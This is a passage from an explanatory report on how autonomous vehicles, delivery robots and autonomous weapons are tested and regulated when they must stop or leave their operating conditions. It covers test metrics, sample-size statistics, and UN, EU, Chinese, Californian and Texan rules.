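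Tests of one robot can't reveal problems that appear only in a fleet, such as the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. The maker should also cut the connection to hundreds of simulated robots at once and send its real operators a flood of simulated requests.

### What to measure

A test report should include at least these five measures:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
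| Missed exits | Share of real exits to which the robot did not respond in time | The robot's own log leaves them out |
| False stops | Stops per 100 hours within the stated conditions | A monitor that hardly ever reacts also scores well |
| Time to standstill | Seconds from crossing the limit until the robot stands still | An average hides the slowest stops |
| Final position | Share of stops that end in each kind of place | A maker may count any standstill as a success |
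| Time to clear | Minutes from standstill until the robot no longer obstructs anyone | In tests, a technician is usually standing by |

No single measure is enough to judge a stop. Time to standstill, for example, means little without the robot's final position, because a robot that halts in the middle of a crossing stops sooner than one that finishes crossing first.

Missed exits are the hardest to count once the robot is in service, because the maker mostly learns about the exits the robot noticed. Testers on a track have their own rain gauge and know when the rain crossed the limit. On the street, the maker has to look for missed exits by comparing the robot's routes with independent records, such as weather radar or lists of roadworks.

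Collisions during stops will probably be too rare for comparing two designs, so testers can also count near misses. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested near-miss indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for a stopping robot would be how close the traffic behind comes to hitting it.

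### How many clean stops are enough

Suppose that each stop fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* stops in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

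*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A maker therefore needs about 3,000 stops without a failure to support the claim that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of testing. If the maker spreads the stops evenly over six limits, the 500 stops at each limit support only the claim that fewer than six in 1,000 fail there.

Failures don't make the claim impossible, but they raise the number of trials:

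| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

The maker has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it starts again after each failure, it will eventually get a clean run by luck. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 stops has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-stop test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. An approver should therefore ask for the results of every run, including abandoned ones. A maker that has fixed a fault can start a new count, but it should be able to show what it changed.

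The test can also reject good robots. A robot that fails on average once in 3,000 stops is three times better than the claim requires, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 stops without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the maker and just as strict.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the trials are independent. If testers make 100 stops a day for 30 days, but success depends on a condition that lasts all day, such as low winter sun, they have in effect run 30 independent trials, not 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%. Testers learn more by varying the day, street, robot and software fault than by repeating the same stop.

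### Why clean trials say little about unknown conditions

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. Suppose one real stop in 100 happens in a condition nobody has tested, such as wet concrete, and the robot always fails there. Its true failure rate is then at least 1%, even if it made three million successful stops in other conditions.

A maker that records the cause of every stop in service can estimate how often future stops will have a cause that is not in its records. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is the proportion of recorded stops whose cause appears only once. If 40 of 10,000 recorded stops have such a cause, about 0.4% of future stops will have a new cause. The maker then has reason to distrust a claimed failure rate far below 0.4%, because the robot's response to new causes is unknown. The estimate works only while the robots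 keep operating in the same places, and it can't count exits that the robots never noticed.

Approvers can also keep some tests secret from the robot's developers. An independent team might lay a strip of wet concrete, or dress an attendant as a police officer who waves the robot back. A few such tests can't establish a failure rate, but they can show that a robot copes only with the conditions its developers rehearsed.

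### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations, covers lane-keeping systems that drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. When the system can't continue, it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request, or immediately if there is a severe failure. The car should aim to brake to a standstill at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on.

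The original limit for these systems was 60 km/h. Amendments summarised in UNECE's *UN R157* (2022), from the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, raised it to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes. The higher speed makes the ten seconds much longer on the road:

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
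| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

When a car is approaching the known end of its permitted stretch, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point. At 130 km/h, that means asking more than half a kilometre ahead. If the problem could not be foreseen, the car asks as soon as it detects it. At that speed, a car that ran into a fog bank could travel 361 m before the stopping manoeuvre began, unless it slowed down for the fog, as it also should under the regulation.

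On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two regulations on automated driving in general (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is its counterpart under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Both require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

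Neither has much legal force yet. The objection period for Regulation 185 runs until the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory to the technical regulation is expected to start bringing it into national law or give notice of why it can't.

Under the new rules, leaving the ODD is one of several reasons for falling back to a mitigated risk condition. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the others as collisions, faults, a remote command to end operation, and a user who fails to take over. It also identifies open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what has to happen afterwards. In another paper, four countries and a European road safety group propose that the car go straight to its fallback when there isn't enough time for a person to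 take over.

The rules do not specify how much testing the fallback needs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance from April 2026 lets assessors test a vehicle inside its ODD, at the boundary or beyond it. Testing the stop requires this range. But a revision that month removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in fallback tests and instead encouraged the maker to justify its own number of scenarios. An approver can therefore ask for 3,000 clean stops, and a maker could argue that 30 are enough.

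Work on amendments is under way. In November 2026, seven governments submitted a proposal with target dates of January 2028 for a first set of drafts and January 2029 for a final set, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models.

### The European Union and China

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, requires the vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. The maker sets the boundaries, but the vehicle must be able to recognise rain and snow, time of day, light, fog,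 lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area.

When the vehicle reaches a boundary, it has to make a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn its operator, if it has one. It should stop in "the safest possible place", braking at no more than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. The text does not list turning back as an option at the boundary, but a vehicle that anticipates the exit can turn back before reaching it.

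The vehicle must also record the reason, the time to within a second and the satellite position when each manoeuvre starts and when it reaches its minimal risk condition. An authority that obtained these records could work out how long each manoeuvre took and roughly where it ended. But satellite coordinates may not show the most important fact about the car's final position, which is whether it stopped on the shoulder or in the lane beside it.

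China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At level 4, the vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. At level 3, it must be able to change lanes to reach the roadside, and should stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

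凤凰网科技 reported that the June draft required vehicles to respond reasonably on their own when communications or remote help fail. This requirement addresses the weakness that the press blamed for the Wuhan stoppage. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. Testers can check the requirement by cutting the communications link at different moments during a stop. The question is still open under the UN rules, and another British paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for vehicles that don't receive the expected remote support.

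Two other Chinese texts described in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* go further in some ways. A draft revision of the national traffic law would require makers to ensure that nobody can switch on automated driving outside its design conditions. That would prevent a trip from starting in the wrong place, but a car also needs to respond when conditions change on the way. Shanghai's rules for test vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, require companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. Most of the other rules set no time limit for recovery.

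### California and Texas

American states' rules for driverless cars partly address the problems the cars cause for emergency crews. California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

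Besides setting a 30-second limit for answering emergency crews, California's rules require companies to give crews a way to override the vehicle by hand. The rules also let local officials close an area to driverless cars with an electronic message, and the cars inside then have two minutes to leave, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The closure message withdraws a clearance in the middle of a trip, so it makes a good test case. At 25 mph, a car can travel about 1.3 km in two minutes, which is enough to leave most fire scenes. In traffic moving at walking pace, it can travel less than 200 m. A maker should test both speeds and decide beforehand where a car that can't get out in time should wait.

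Police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars since 1 July, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must also give crews instructions for removing a vehicle from the road.

To get a permit in California, a maker of ordinary cars needs 50,000 test miles at each phase and a "structured safety case", according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. For heavy vehicles, the requirement is 500,000 miles. This mileage is useful evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about stopping. If a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD) once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles include about 50 exits. Even if it handled all of them well, the 95% upper confidence bound on its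 failure rate would be about 6%.

Texas has required companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to hold a state authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that the rules followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Companies must file a plan for emergency crews with the state's public safety department, and the public can now report serious safety concerns online.

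According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the vehicle must, among other things, be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails and can no longer perform. This requirement mentions failures but not ODD exits, in which the system may be working perfectly. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines the levels of automation by reference to SAE's J3016, under which a level 4 system has to handle ODD exits too. But the law also defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition, and a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could meet that definition.

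Federal guidance may eventually fill some of these gaps. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that could cover roadworks, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

### Factory machines, AI systems and weapons

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as robot arms and warehouse robots, but not cars that have road approval. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and it works with some autonomy, its control system must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule restricts only the machine's job and the area it works in. A warehouse robot that drove into the car park would breach it. A delivery robot on a flooded pavement might not, because it would still be doing its job inside its area. The maker must still assess the flooding risk under other parts of the regulation.

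The EU is phasing in the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". A button that cut the power to a standing humanoid would not satisfy this. The Act's introductory recitals also suggest fail-safe plans that interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and impose no duties. The Act leaves most road vehicles to vehicle law.

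Some of the clearest limits on time and place are for weapons. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires them to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so has to end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for limits on the duration, area and scale of such weapons' use. The directive binds only the US military, which can change it, and no treaty yet sets such limits specifically for autonomous weapons.

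A time limit is fairly easy to test, because a timer works whatever the enemy does. An area limit depends on accurate position data, and an enemy has good reason to jam or forge the satellite signals that provide it, so testers need to jam and forge them too. They also have to check what happens after the engagement ends, because a flying munition that stops searching still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere.

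### Fixed tests or a safety case

Approvers can set fixed tests with pass marks or ask the maker to argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough. UN Regulation 157 relies heavily on fixed limits, and the new UN rules rely more on the safety case.

Fixed tests are the same for every maker and easy to check. An approver with a stopwatch and a brake sensor can measure whether a car waited ten seconds and braked at less than 4 m/s², without understanding its software or trusting anyone's judgement. A failure is also hard for the maker to dispute, which matters when the maker knows far more about the system than the approver does.

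But a car can pass with a poor stop. Suppose it waits ten seconds, switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently and comes to rest in the middle lane just beyond a bend. It has met the limits on time and braking, but a lorry may still hit it. If the test always uses the same straight track, the maker may never find out that the car stops badly near bends. Adding a bend to the test fixes that case, but no list of tests can cover every robot and every street.

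A safety case can address the particular robot and the places where it works. For the delivery robot, the maker would have to claim that it detects deep water, can back away from it, and stops where cyclists can see it, and provide evidence for each claim. A good case also sets out what would prove it wrong. Safety cases suit designs that the rule writers did not foresee, including learned systems that change with every software update. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, supports the draft technical regulation's focus on performance over prescription in its comment (AAMVA, 2026).

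Performance requirements can still contain numbers, but those in this draft mostly don't. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. The maker therefore chooses most of the claims it will be judged on.

That could allow a poor stop too. A maker could claim that its car always reaches a mitigated risk condition within 20 seconds, and support the claim with 3,000 clean simulated stops. The claim and the results could both be accurate for a car that always stops in its lane, if the simulation had no traffic behind it. This is Smith's circularity again, because the maker has defined success as whatever the car can do. The approver would have to notice what the claim and the simulation leave out, which is harder than timing a stop.

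In-service monitoring might not reveal the problem either. SAE's paper of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, points out that makers do not have to report conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop, or report a stop in an unsafe location as a failure to reach the condition. A British paper from September found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so an approver who worked only from the assessment section could miss them.

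The two approaches work better together. China's standard combines a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. For the stop, the approver could let the maker argue which places are acceptable, then test the robot at unannounced crossings of its own choosing and fail any robot that ends up outside those places. It should also require the maker to report where every stop in service ended. A regulator can withdraw an approval when the evidence no longer supports it, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways, but it has to receive that evidence first.
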